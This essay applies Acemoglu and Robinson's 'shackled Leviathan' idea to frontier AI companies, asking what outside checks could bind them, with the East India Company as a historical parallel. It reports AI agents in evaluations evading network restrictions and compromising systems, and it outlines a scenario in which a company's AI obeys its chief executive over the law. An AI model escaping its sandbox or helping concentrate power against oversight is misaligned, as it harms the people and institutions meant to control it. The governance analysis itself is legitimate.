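# Can frontier AI companies be bound the way states are?

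## What is a shackled Leviathan, and why apply the idea to AI companies?

A shackled Leviathan is a state strong enough to keep order and provide public services, in a society organised enough to hold it to account. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson coined the term and made it the central idea of *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), their history of how some countries became free. "Leviathan" comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used the name of a biblical sea monster for a power able to impose order on everyone under it. Hobbes thought people should submit to such a power because life without one was worse. Acemoglu and Robinson agree that people need the state, but they don't think people should have to submit to it.

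Their argument is about states, but since about 2023 a few scholars have applied similar reasoning to the companies that train the most capable AI systems. These companies' decisions affect many people who have no formal say in them.

### The corridor

*The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, a World Bank lecture by Acemoglu and Robinson, starts with the roughly 4,200-year-old story of Gilgamesh, king of Uruk. He gave his people walls, temples and security, and then took their sons and daughters as he pleased. The citizens appealed to the god Anu, who created Enkidu, a double as strong as the king, so that the two would hold each other back. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is a poor solution because somebody then has to control Enkidu. They would rather have the citizens control the king themselves.

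They define liberty as freedom from violence, the threat of violence and dominance. They take the idea of dominance from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who considers a person dominated when someone else can harm them at will. A kind master still dominates under this definition, because nobody could stop him if he decided to be cruel.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory can be drawn as a chart of the power of society against the power of the state. By "the state" they mean government institutions and the elites who run them. "Society" is everyone else, and its power consists of norms against hierarchy and the ability to organise from below. The Tiv of pre-colonial Nigeria had strong norms and no state. They curbed men who grew too powerful by accusing them of witchcraft, which kept rulers from arising but gave the Tiv no way to control a ruler once one arose. Acemoglu and Robinson call this condition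 the absent Leviathan, and Robinson, in an interview with Nick Spencer, gave Yemen and Lebanon as modern cases. Their standard example of the despotic Leviathan, a strong state over a weak society, is China. The narrow corridor lies between these two conditions, where state and society are both strong and neither can dominate the other. They place Britain and the United States in the corridor.

Staying in the corridor takes continual effort. A state that takes on new tasks also gains new ways to control people, so society has to organise further to keep up, and a better-organised society demands more from the state. Acemoglu and Robinson call this race the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs with Alice as fast as she can but stays in the same place. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the book, describes state and society growing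 more powerful together within the corridor as new problems require collective action.

Friedrich Hayek feared that the Beveridge Report of 1942, the plan for Britain's welfare state, was a step toward serfdom. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that a bigger state is tolerable if society's power grows with it. They point to Sweden in the 1930s, where a coalition of workers and farmers enlarged the state and tightened public control over it at the same time. If the same reasoning applies to AI companies, the main concern is the strength of whatever can check them, and there is no particular reason to keep them small.

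Acemoglu and Robinson also disagree with older theories, such as the political scientist Samuel Huntington's, that a country must build working institutions before it widens participation or else fall into disorder. In *Paths to Inclusive Political Institutions* (2016), they argue that rulers who build a state without society's cooperation can use it to keep society weak, so wider participation may never come. In their formal model of the contest between state and society, in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2023), the outcome likewise depends on each side's starting strength. The proposal to build AI capability now and add accountability when we need it is roughly Huntington's position, and I think it faces the same objection.

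### Athens, and the means of binding a state

Ancient Athens is one of their examples of a state entering the corridor. After the palace kingdoms of Bronze Age Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, small communities with weak chiefs took their place. In 594 BC the lawgiver Solon created institutions that formalized this rough balance of power. He reserved the highest offices for the rich, but every free man could attend the assembly, and any citizen could sit on the juries that heard appeals against officials' decisions. Tyrants returned for a time. Then a popular uprising brought Cleisthenes to power in 508 BC, and he added ostracism.

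Each year the assembly voted on whether to banish someone. If at least 6,000 people voted yes, every citizen could write a name on a piece of broken pottery, and whoever's name came up most often had to leave Athens for ten years. The Athenians banished only 15 people this way in 180 years. One was Themistocles, who had masterminded the victory over the Persian fleet at Salamis but whose power had come to worry his fellow citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson think ostracism worked mainly as a threat, though they note that the classicist Sara Forsdyke reads it more as a way of settling quarrels within the elite. They also argue that the controls made the Athenian state stronger, because citizens who were confident they could restrain it let it raise taxes and take on public tasks.

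Societies have found other ways to bind their rulers, and six of them recur.

- Control of taxes. A ruler who cannot raise money alone has to bargain with those who grant it. Before 1688 the English Crown often broke the terms of its loans. Afterwards major changes to taxes or loans needed Parliament's assent, and the political economist Andy Hall, in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), retells the well-known argument that the bargain held because both sides now had reasons to keep it.
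- Elections, which let people replace their rulers at a known date and without a fight.
- Courts. Magna Carta promised in 1215 that no free man would suffer punishment except by the lawful judgment of his peers.
- Divided government. In the Roman Republic consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each obstruct the others, and the tribunes had a veto.
- Free association. In Poland in the 1980s the trade union Solidarity gave people opposed to the communist state a way to act together, which Robinson credits with helping to push the country into the corridor.
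- The ability to leave. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, explains that colonial rulers in North America and Australia tried to impose harsh, extractive regimes on poorer European settlers and failed, partly because the settlers could move to open land.

None of these works just by being written down. In the same lecture, Acemoglu separates *de jure* power, which political institutions assign, from *de facto* power, which depends on who has resources and who can organise. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, he says, "True democracy and liberty don't originate from checks and balances". In his view, they come from people mobilising to defend their freedoms, and the constitutional text records the result. On this view, a better charter would bind an AI company only if an organised group could defend it when the company wanted to change it.

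### From states to AI companies

In late 2026, only a few companies are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are young companies built around AI. Google and Meta fund their AI work from large advertising businesses. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now includes xAI, the developer of Grok. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have released many of their models for anyone to download and run.

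The case for treating these companies as a problem of power rests partly on Pettit's idea of dominance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) assesses the voluntary safety commitments of frontier laboratories and rates them as failing on this point, because the companies can interfere in people's lives through what they deploy and the people affected have no practical way to contest it. The paper also finds no institution able to compel a laboratory to change, delay or withdraw a deployment. Some laboratories have held models back because of their own tests, but, like a kind master, they could have chosen otherwise.

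The companies' leaders have described a related problem. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe that each company can slow itself but not the others, so all of them may move faster than any of them thinks wise.

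There is a Red Queen problem here too. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will gain political and economic power, lobby against restraint, and perhaps use their own systems to sway public opinion. If so, a counterweight that is adequate today will have to grow stronger to remain adequate.

In 2017, two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk in an email that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he "could become a dictator" if he chose. Hall's essay in Free Systems opens with that email and comes closest to treating the company itself as the Leviathan. Hall takes three principles from constitutional history: divide power, make the limits self-enforcing, and build institutions that outlast their founders. He argues that the constitutions AI companies write for their models meet none of the three, and that real constraints must be in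 place before the most powerful systems arrive, because afterwards a company may be able to evade them. He proposes an outside board of five to seven members for Anthropic, with guaranteed access to internal deliberations and perhaps the authority to delay any deployment by 90 days. The proposal is deliberately modest, and Hall says it falls short of constitutional government.

The economist Samuel Hammond discussed the idea of the corridor earlier, in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation about what AI will do to institutions. In the first essay, he imagines that everyone suddenly owns cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. The glasses might reveal a friend's tumour, but they would also wreck privacy and security. In the second, he argues that such powers will tend to collect in private hands, because constitutional rights mainly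 restrain governments. His example is a near-perfect AI lie detector. The Fifth Amendment protects accused people in the United States from having to incriminate themselves, but it doesn't bind most private organisations. American law does bar employers from requiring lie-detector tests, but that ban would be very hard to enforce if a test needed only a secret recording of someone's face.

The third Foundation for American Innovation essay extends this to a "techno-feudalist" future in which slow governments lose one function after another to private providers. Hammond's precedent is ride-hailing. In markets like New York, taxis went from about 90 per cent of trips to about 10 per cent in five years, and control over the trade passed from a public commission to competing platforms. By the 2040s in this scenario, which Hammond says is speculative, large corporations are as powerful as today's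 nation-states. The essay also argues against the need for new shackles. Hammond thinks private organisations can be easier to trust than governments because competition, reputation and contracts constrain them, and people who dislike the terms can go elsewhere. That is plausible for an airport or a gated community, but whether it holds for a frontier AI company depends on how much competition it really faces and how easily people can leave.

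Hammond's Leviathan is still the state. He names "a constrained AI Leviathan" as the goal but defers it to a fourth essay. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) also focus on the state in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They ask how artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, could push a country out of the corridor, either by strengthening state surveillance or by shifting legitimacy from the state to private actors equipped with AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) borrows more widely from constitutional and corporate law, proposing fiduciary duties for those who deploy AI and oversight bodies with subpoena power. The political scientist Allison Stanger has compared AI companies with the East India Company. Some of these sketches are good, but none goes through the means of binding a state one by one and tests whether each has a working counterpart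 inside or around an AI company.

### What a check needs in order to bind

A check binds a company if it works when the company would rather it didn't. For that, whoever holds the check needs four things:

- information: they can see the decision or the danger, early enough and in enough detail to act;
- a lever: they can stop the company, or impose a cost it cannot shrug off;
- a motive: they have more to lose by keeping quiet than by using the lever;
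- independence: the company cannot dismiss them, cut off their money or rewrite their powers.

Rosenbacke and colleagues reach nearly the same list from governance theory and a catalogue of fifty older safeguards. They call the lever "authority" and replace motive with accountability, which serves a similar purpose because someone who will answer for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the subject, but the conditions are hardly new.

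Britain's annual car inspection, the MOT test, is an everyday example. The tester examines the brakes, can refuse the certificate, risks losing the right to test if dangerous cars get through, and does not work for the driver. All four conditions are necessary, because having three does not make up for missing the fourth. If the tester cannot get under the car, worn brakes pass unseen. If the tester can only give advice, the driver can ignore it and keep driving. A tester whom nobody audits has little reason to fail a car. A tester on the driver's payroll will be tempted to pass worn brakes, even with a clear view of them and full formal powers.

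Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was in that last position. It could inspect the energy company's books and refuse to sign them, but Enron was paying it millions. It signed, and both firms collapsed. The failure at Credit Suisse is harder to classify. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over the bank. It voiced concern for years and used many of those powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA said afterwards that its powers needed strengthening, so the problem may have been inadequate powers or FINMA's reluctance to use the ones it had.

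All four conditions also have to be met in time. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. An outsider who relied on the company's reports would probably have learned of the danger even later.

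In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. This would give them much of the information they need, but not the power to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no frontier laboratory that had said who outside the company can stop anything.

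## Can a company be a Leviathan without a monopoly on violence?

Hobbes's Leviathan could force people to obey. No AI company can do that, so a sceptic may reasonably question whether the name applies.

The sceptic can draw a good argument from the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined a state in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) as a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Under this definition, people other than officials can still use force with the state's permission. A guard at a data centre may push an intruder out, but only because the law allows it, and the state can change the law.

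By this standard an AI company is a subject like any other. A government can jail its executives, seize its servers and revoke its corporate charter, and the company has no soldiers to resist with. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the record share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. An AI company also relies on the state's courts and police to deter theft of its most valuable property, its model weights, which are the numbers that training produces. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists further methods open to governments, such as cutting a company off from the electricity grid, restricting its supply of chips or making it pass outside safety evaluations. These should work well against companies whose computers sit in enormous buildings that cannot move.

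So no AI company is sovereign in the sense of having no authority above it, but one could still dominate people. For Pettit, a master needs only the ability to harm others at will. Weber wrote that force is not the normal or only means of a state. Day to day, a ruler depends on people's habit of obeying, a loyal staff, and control of the money and equipment needed to govern. A company could have much of this without an army.

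The East India Company also had an army. It is the hardest case for the view that companies always remain subjects of a state, and there is a long record of what the state had to do to bind it.

### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it the sole right to English trade around the Indian Ocean. Stanger's essay *The AI Raj* (2025), which the blog (Roughly) Daily excerpts at length, notes that the Company received little else beyond the right to open trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its business. The Crown then added powers one at a time. Inkstick's *The Company and the State, Part I* recounts that the Crown handed over Bombay, with full sovereignty over the port and island, and let the Company mint its own money from 1677.

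The East India Company's real change of character came in Bengal. The historian William Dalrymple describes the Battle of Plassey in 1757 as a palace coup. According to the Lowy Institute's review of his book *The Anarchy*, Bengali bankers paid the Company more than £4 million to remove a ruler they disliked. In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam, whom the Company's troops had defeated, signed an order replacing his own tax officials in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa with the Company's men. Dalrymple calls this an "involuntary privatisation" in an essay that TRANSCEND Media Service carries under the title *The East India Company*.

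About 20 million people lived in those provinces. In a 1769 speech to Parliament quoted by ProMarket, Robert Clive, who had led the conquest, said the Company took in five to six million pounds a year and had 50,000 soldiers. Its army later grew to more than 200,000, twice the size of Britain's. The Company also ran courts. The politician Edmund Burke called it "a state in the guise of a merchant", and Adam Smith called it "a strange absurdity", according to History News Network's *William Dalrymple's Case Study*.

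In Bengal, then, a company really was a Leviathan. Its claim to rule was less clear, because it governed under an English charter and an emperor's order, so on paper its authority belonged to others. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, by the political scientist Swati Srivastava, draws on the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. Srivastava found that as the Company grew through war, it stopped treating its authority as a privilege granted by Crown and Parliament and began to claim it as its own right. That claim forced the English state, which had tolerated the ambiguity until then, to decide who was sovereign.

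Parliament bound the Company in stages.

- In 1773 the Company had gone bust after plunder and famine in Bengal, and it needed a loan. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* explains that the government lent the money in exchange for recognition of the state's ultimate authority over the Indian territories. It then leased political control back to the Company. A new governor-general and a council of four took charge in India, and a royal court opened in Calcutta the next year.
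- In 1784 William Pitt's India Act set up a Board of Control, a committee of six government appointees, to supervise how the Company governed. The directors kept the right to make most appointments.
- In 1813 a new charter asserted the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over all the Company's territories. It also ended most of the monopoly on trade with India.
- In 1833 the Company surrendered its remaining trading monopolies, including the China trade, as The Victorian Web notes. The Board of Control gained full authority over it.
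- In 1858, after the Indian Rebellion, the Crown took over the territories and the army and disbanded the Company's navy. What remained of the Company closed in 1874.

The first of these steps came eight years after the Company won the taxes of Bengal, and the last came 85 years after the first. Parliament had leverage throughout. UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858* describes how Parliament extended the charter for only twenty years at a time, so the Company had to bargain again and lost something at each renewal. But Parliament was less well informed, because letters from Calcutta spent months at sea.

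Parliament's motive and independence were even weaker. Common Dreams reports that Dalrymple, in an August 2026 New York Times essay, estimated that about 40 per cent of members of Parliament owned shares in the Company and one in 20 sat on its board. Much like Enron's auditor, these members profited from the company they were supposed to check. Parliament's two largest steps to control the Company followed disasters that shareholders could not ignore, first bankruptcy and then a rebellion that began among the Company's own Indian soldiers.

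Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations", even corporations with armies. Britain did master the East India Company, but the Company's Indian subjects gained less from this than the phrase suggests. They could not vote under either the Company or the Crown. Acemoglu and Robinson's complaint about Enkidu applies here too, since nobody in Bengal controlled the Crown either.

### The "AI Raj"

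"Raj" is the usual name for British rule in India. Stanger uses "AI Raj" to claim that technology companies are taking over public functions as the East India Company did, but in months rather than generations. She argues that each gain in efficiency is used to justify handing over the next power. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which Elon Musk led in 2025. Its staff got access to federal payment systems to look for waste, and within weeks there were reports that they could also alter government databases, including Social Security records. Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) quotes three ways she expects private power to grow: algorithms that capture information systems, infrastructure that its owners turn into a weapon, and cryptocurrency that escapes public control.

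DOGE is a weak parallel because it was part of the government, its staff owed their access to the president, and Musk left within months. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, calls his time in an office beside the White House "predictably brief". Stanger's other examples are Meta, the satellite internet service Starlink, and World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business linked to the Trump family. All three have public influence, but hardly any of it comes from training AI models.

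The larger difference is that AI developers govern no territory, collect no taxes and command no soldiers. A person who dislikes ChatGPT can stop using it, with some inconvenience, but a Bengali farmer in 1770 had to pay the Company's collectors. Dalrymple himself wrote in *The Anarchy*, as quoted by History News Network, that the largest modern corporations are "tame beasts" compared with the Company.

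He is more worried in his 2026 essay. He points out that in June 2025 the US Army made senior executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. He thinks holding federal positions directly gives them one advantage over their eighteenth-century counterparts. But a commission also puts its holder under military orders, so it is weak evidence that the companies are gaining power over the government.

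The comparison with the East India Company makes binding AI companies look easier than it is. The Company's charter expired every twenty years, which gave Parliament a regular opportunity to demand concessions. An American corporation's charter normally has no end date, so lawmakers who want a concession have to find another opportunity to demand it.

The other concerns distance. The Company was subject to the government in London, but it ruled people who lived far away, and no other government could discipline it. Frontier developers are in a similar but milder position, because many of their users live in countries whose governments cannot arrest the executives or seize the main data centres. Such a government can ban a model, but its own citizens then lose access to it. Singh and Reuel give the example of Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7 per cent of GDP in 2024, and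 suggest that a company might deter strict oversight in a country like that merely by threatening to leave. The powers over AI companies that the sceptic attributes to governments are really those of Washington or Beijing.

Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, has since made a case more closely about AI. She argues that the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure it runs on and revises the rules for using it whenever it likes. The claim about infrastructure is too broad. She notes that one laboratory has promised to buy $250 billion of services from a single cloud provider, so it plainly rents much of its infrastructure. The claim about rules is stronger, because a developer can usually change what its model will do, and for whom, without asking anyone who relies on it.

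### Power without force

The political economist Susan Strange's account of power fits this case better than Weber's. In *States and Markets* (1988), she distinguished relational power, the ability to get someone to do what they otherwise would not, from structural power, the ability to shape the conditions under which others must act. She found structural power in security, production, credit and knowledge. For example, a bank that decides who can borrow strongly influences what gets built without giving anyone orders.

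AI developers have their strongest claim to being Leviathans in the area of knowledge. Machine learning began in publicly funded universities, but *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Universities can study the most capable closed systems only through whatever access the developers allow.

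Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a risk consultancy, went further in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), arguing that the biggest technology companies have become geopolitical actors with a form of sovereignty over digital space that governments do not fully control. One of his examples was the response to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, when Facebook and Twitter suspended the accounts of Donald Trump, the sitting president, without any order from a court or an agency. The companies could take away his audience for a while, but they could not keep him out of office. Four years later he was president again, and *Silicon Sovereigns* describes him giving technology executives precedence over his own cabinet at the inauguration.

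In *Cloud Empires* (2022), Vili Lehdonvirta argues that the companies that built online marketplaces ended up ruling them like autocrats, although early enthusiasts had expected the internet to free people from overbearing institutions. Trade among millions of strangers needs someone to write rules and settle disputes, and the platforms' owners took on the job. Their heaviest penalty is exclusion. A seller whom Amazon removes may lose their livelihood without anyone touching them, and this is probably the closest thing a company has to Weber's physical force. How much harm it does depends on the seller's alternatives.

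Whole countries can be excluded too. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "weaponised interdependence" to describe how centralised networks can be used to coerce those who rely on them. *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) gives the example of SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank payments. The United States has used SWIFT for pressure without owning it. A company at the centre of a network may therefore become its government's instrument, and it can have power over foreigners while being weak against its own government.

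Susana Coroado is more cautious in *Leviathan vs Goliath* (2023), which Singh and Reuel summarise. She does not expect large technology companies to replace states, because economic power does not necessarily aim at political power and may be unable to substitute for it. But they might still become rich enough to capture governments or, at times, ignore them. Capture matters for the sceptic's argument because a captured state keeps its monopoly on violence, and so still meets Weber's test, while the company has allies deciding when the state uses violence. Britain was in a similar position when many legislators held Company shares.

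Singh and Reuel object that most of this literature treats states and companies as rivals. Governments also subsidise AI companies and shield them from competition law, and the companies supply surveillance and weapons that make governments stronger. Their evidence for how much power companies have is uneven. For instance, they note that Google, Amazon and OpenAI are valued at more than the GDP of many small countries. But a valuation is an estimate of a company's worth based on its whole future, while GDP is one year's output, and neither measures how much power a company or state has over others.

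### What AI developers can already do

Most of these theories predate the current models. Since then, frontier developers have acquired some abilities that used to belong mainly to governments, most clearly the ability to break into well-defended computer systems.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, because of a leap in its ability to hack. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations, about 50 by Stanger's count, so that they could secure their software. Stanger grants that this may well have been responsible, but objects that a private firm made the decision alone, with no public deliberation and no one to hold it accountable. Anthropic was in effect choosing whose systems would become safer first, and a hospital or foreign ministry that was not on the list had no public body to appeal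 to.

How much power this gave Anthropic depends on how far ahead the model was. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Seven months of access that few others have is a long time for a spy or a thief, but much too short to build lasting power unless the same company keeps getting there first. Anthropic itself made a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, generally available on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

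The capability has kept growing, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. But a company can do less with it than a government can. An intelligence agency may break into foreign networks with its own country's approval, while employees of an AI company who did the same on their own initiative would be committing a crime. This difference matters because Weber defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate violence. The main thing a developer can lawfully do with a state-like capability is decide who else gets it.

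Persuasion is another candidate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A developer with a widely used chatbot could in principle use this ability to fight its own regulation, which is one of the dangers described in *The Closing Window*.

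Covert AI persuasion looks weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Opponents can see open persuasion and answer it, often with the same tools. Governments never had a monopoly on it, since newspapers, churches and political parties have always competed with them.

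Neither ability amounts to force. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a developer might get closer to it. Cotra expects people to need AI more and more to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already rely on it to find and patch flaws quickly enough. Auditors may need it against automated fraud, and armies against other armies that use it. If AI then began to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months, which means little today, could grow into a vast gap in capability. Eventually, only the leading company's AI could defend anyone against that same AI, and police and armed forces would depend on one supplier. If that supplier had trained its system to obey the chief executive, the official chain of command would mean very little. The company might instead keep its best system to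 itself and use it to develop weapons.

This scenario depends on several conditions all holding, as Cotra acknowledges. She observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Unless very fast progress or something else puts one company far ahead, a government can buy from a rival. Still, the scenario exposes a weakness in the sceptic's argument, which assumes that a state's control over force is secure.

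In his lecture, Weber wrote that in older political orders, the people who carried out a ruler's commands often owned the means of doing so, and the ruler had to share power with them. The modern state began when monarchs took the means of war and administration from these people and hired officials to use means that the state owned. An army that ran on a rented AI model would partly reverse this. The state would keep its legal monopoly on force, but a private company would own something the army needed in order to work.

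### Dependence in place of force

As of December 2026, no developer is known to have that kind of hold over a major army. The leading developers have power mostly because they control things that other people want or need and would lose a lot by going without. This amounts to domination in Pettit's sense wherever nobody outside a developer can stop it from misusing its position. The source of the developers' power also changes which checks are likely to work.

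A government can use force to shut down a developer, but this also cuts off every ministry, hospital and business that uses its models, so the threat becomes less believable as reliance grows. Parliament had a similar difficulty with the East India Company in 1773, and took authority over it in exchange for a rescue the Company badly needed. A power to delay one release or open one set of records is easier to use than a power to shut down a developer, because it does less damage to the people it should protect.

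A government can also become less dependent without a confrontation if it has several adequate suppliers, because it then has less to fear from any one of them. Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves companies less time to make their systems safe, and that an even race is hard to engineer. She prefers two rules that would require developers to offer for sale any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law over the company. An outside party would have to verify compliance with both rules, and it would again need access and independence.

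The companies are themselves dependent on others. The East India Company could take its revenue from Bengal at gunpoint, but an AI developer relies on people who can, at least in principle, refuse to supply its electricity, chips, capital and skilled work, or to buy its products.

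## What makes a company's power legitimate, and to whom does it answer?

Power is legitimate, roughly, when its holder has a justified claim to it and the people under it have good reason to accept it. The holder answers to whoever can demand an explanation and impose a penalty if the explanation is poor. Democracies base their claim to legitimacy largely on answering to the people they govern, while companies base theirs mostly on property and contract. Legitimacy is about rights, such as a public right to influence a company's decisions. A utility could hurt an AI developer by refusing to sell it electricity, but that would not give the public such a right.

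### State and company compared

The table compares a democratic state with an ordinary American company, because most frontier developers outside China are American.

| | Democratic state | American company |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A constitution and regular elections | A charter from a state such as Delaware, property rights and contracts |
| Who may take part | Adult citizens, with one vote each | Shareholders, usually in proportion to their shares |
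| Who may leave | Residents, if another country will admit them | Customers, employees and investors, by ending a contract or selling shares |
| Who can remove the leaders | Voters, and often the legislature | The board can dismiss the chief executive, and whoever holds enough votes can replace the board |
| Duty to give reasons | Agencies and courts must usually explain their decisions in public | Mainly to shareholders, regulators and courts, on matters the law specifies |
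| How it can end | Conquest, break-up or union with another state | Bankruptcy, takeover or a vote to dissolve |

A company's authority comes partly from government, which grants its charter and enforces its contracts. But a company allots votes for its leaders by share, not by person as a state does, so someone with no shares has no vote, however much the company's decisions affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose, but the public doesn't elect those directors either.

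Leaving a company is easier than leaving a country, since a customer can cancel a subscription in minutes but an emigrant needs a visa and probably a new job. But many of the people AI affects never signed up for anything, so they have nothing to cancel. Companies can also change leaders faster than states, because a board can dismiss a chief executive overnight without waiting for an election.

An American agency that wants to impose a new rule must normally publish a draft, respond to significant comments and explain its choice. A court can strike the rule down if the reasoning is arbitrary. Anthropic had no such duty when it chose who would get Claude Mythos Preview first.

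Companies can go bankrupt, and that risk disciplines them in a way that has no real equivalent for states. When a company fails, its investors lose their money and the country carries on. The risk disciplines a company less if a government comes to depend on it and feels obliged to rescue it, as Britain did with the East India Company in 1773.

### The case for corporate power

Defenders of corporate power can accept all these differences and still deny that a company needs a democratic mandate. Its customers, employees and investors agreed to deal with it. If it treats them badly, competitors can offer better terms. Its purpose is limited. A carmaker, for example, has no say over anyone's schooling or religion. It also has to obey laws that elected legislators can change. On this view, the public already controls companies through the state, so a second vote inside each firm would be redundant.

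This is convincing for a bakery, but less so for a company that trains general-purpose AI. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists OpenAI's three main goals as automating AI research, accelerating the economy and giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI, and goals that broad limit the company very little.

The defence also doesn't cover people who have no contract with the developer. Suppose a thief uses a model to break into a hospital's computers and publishes its patients' records. The patients never agreed to the developer's terms, probably own none of its shares and have no subscription to cancel. Consent and competition don't protect them, so they have to rely on the law. Patients in California can at least vote for legislators who regulate the developer, but patients in Kenya can't, and their own government has little power over an American company.

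Bystanders to a company's decisions arguably need somebody who can act for them, with enough information and power to make the company change course. Some political theorists go further and hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, that principle is too broad. A new bakery affects every other baker in town, but hardly anyone thinks they should get a vote on whether it opens. Legal systems usually protect bystanders by other means, such as safety standards, inspections and compensation for injury.

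### Firms as governments

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson attacks what looks like the strongest part of the defence, the voluntary contract. In *Private Government* (2017), she argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, so firms have governments too. She calls a government private when the people under it have no standing to question what it does.

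In her preface to the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*, Anderson describes American employers as dictators whose power reaches into their workers' lives off duty. Jacobin's *Where Despots Rule* (2017) gives examples. Some employers have denied workers toilet breaks, and in most of the United States an employer can legally dismiss someone for their political affiliation or for being "too attractive".

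Anderson thinks the language of free contract dates from a different economy. As she explains in IPPR's *How employers rule our lives*, egalitarians before the Industrial Revolution admired markets because they pictured independent people trading as equals, like Adam Smith's butcher and his customers. Large-scale industry then put most people to work under a boss, but people continued to picture markets the old way.

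The book includes four commentaries, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Private Government*, and two of them bear directly on companies' right to rule. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks Anderson understates how much competition for workers restrains employers, and argues that some restrictions on employees protect their colleagues. The philosopher Niko Kolodny is more sympathetic, but asks what exactly is wrong with taking orders at work when people can quit. Both replies are strongest for workers who have good alternatives to their current jobs, and AI researchers have some of the best alternatives of any workers.

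Anderson's point that a voluntary contract can create a ruler carries over to AI companies. Users and business customers accept terms the developer wrote, and the developer can suspend anyone it thinks has broken them. Her argument doesn't cover the hospital patients, though, because nobody gives them orders.

### Rules that companies write for their own models

Developers also write rules for their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the current version of which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, describes the values Anthropic tries to train into Claude and explains the reasons for them. It mostly favors good judgment over fixed rules, but it includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself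 asks.

The constitution includes three tests for whether power is legitimate. Did the holder gain it by fair means, such as building better products or winning elections? Do courts, elections, a free press or other institutions check it? Does the holder act openly?

Anthropic does fairly well on two of its own tests. It won its position largely by building products that people wanted, and it released its whole constitution for anyone to read and reuse. It does worse on accountability. Courts and journalists can check the company, but when Anthropic, its business customers and its users disagree about safety, Anthropic's own official processes "get the final say". If someone at Anthropic bypasses those processes, Askell and colleagues want Claude to stop treating that person's instructions as legitimate. For harmful decisions made through the official processes, they point to internal safeguards,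 which they hope to strengthen.

A week after the constitution came out, Andy Hall called it "enlightened absolutism" in Free Systems. He compared it to the rule of Frederick the Great of Prussia, who wrote philosophy, corresponded with Voltaire and believed in religious tolerance. No institution preserved Frederick's values, so his successors did not have to share them. Hall's three principles explain why he made this criticism.

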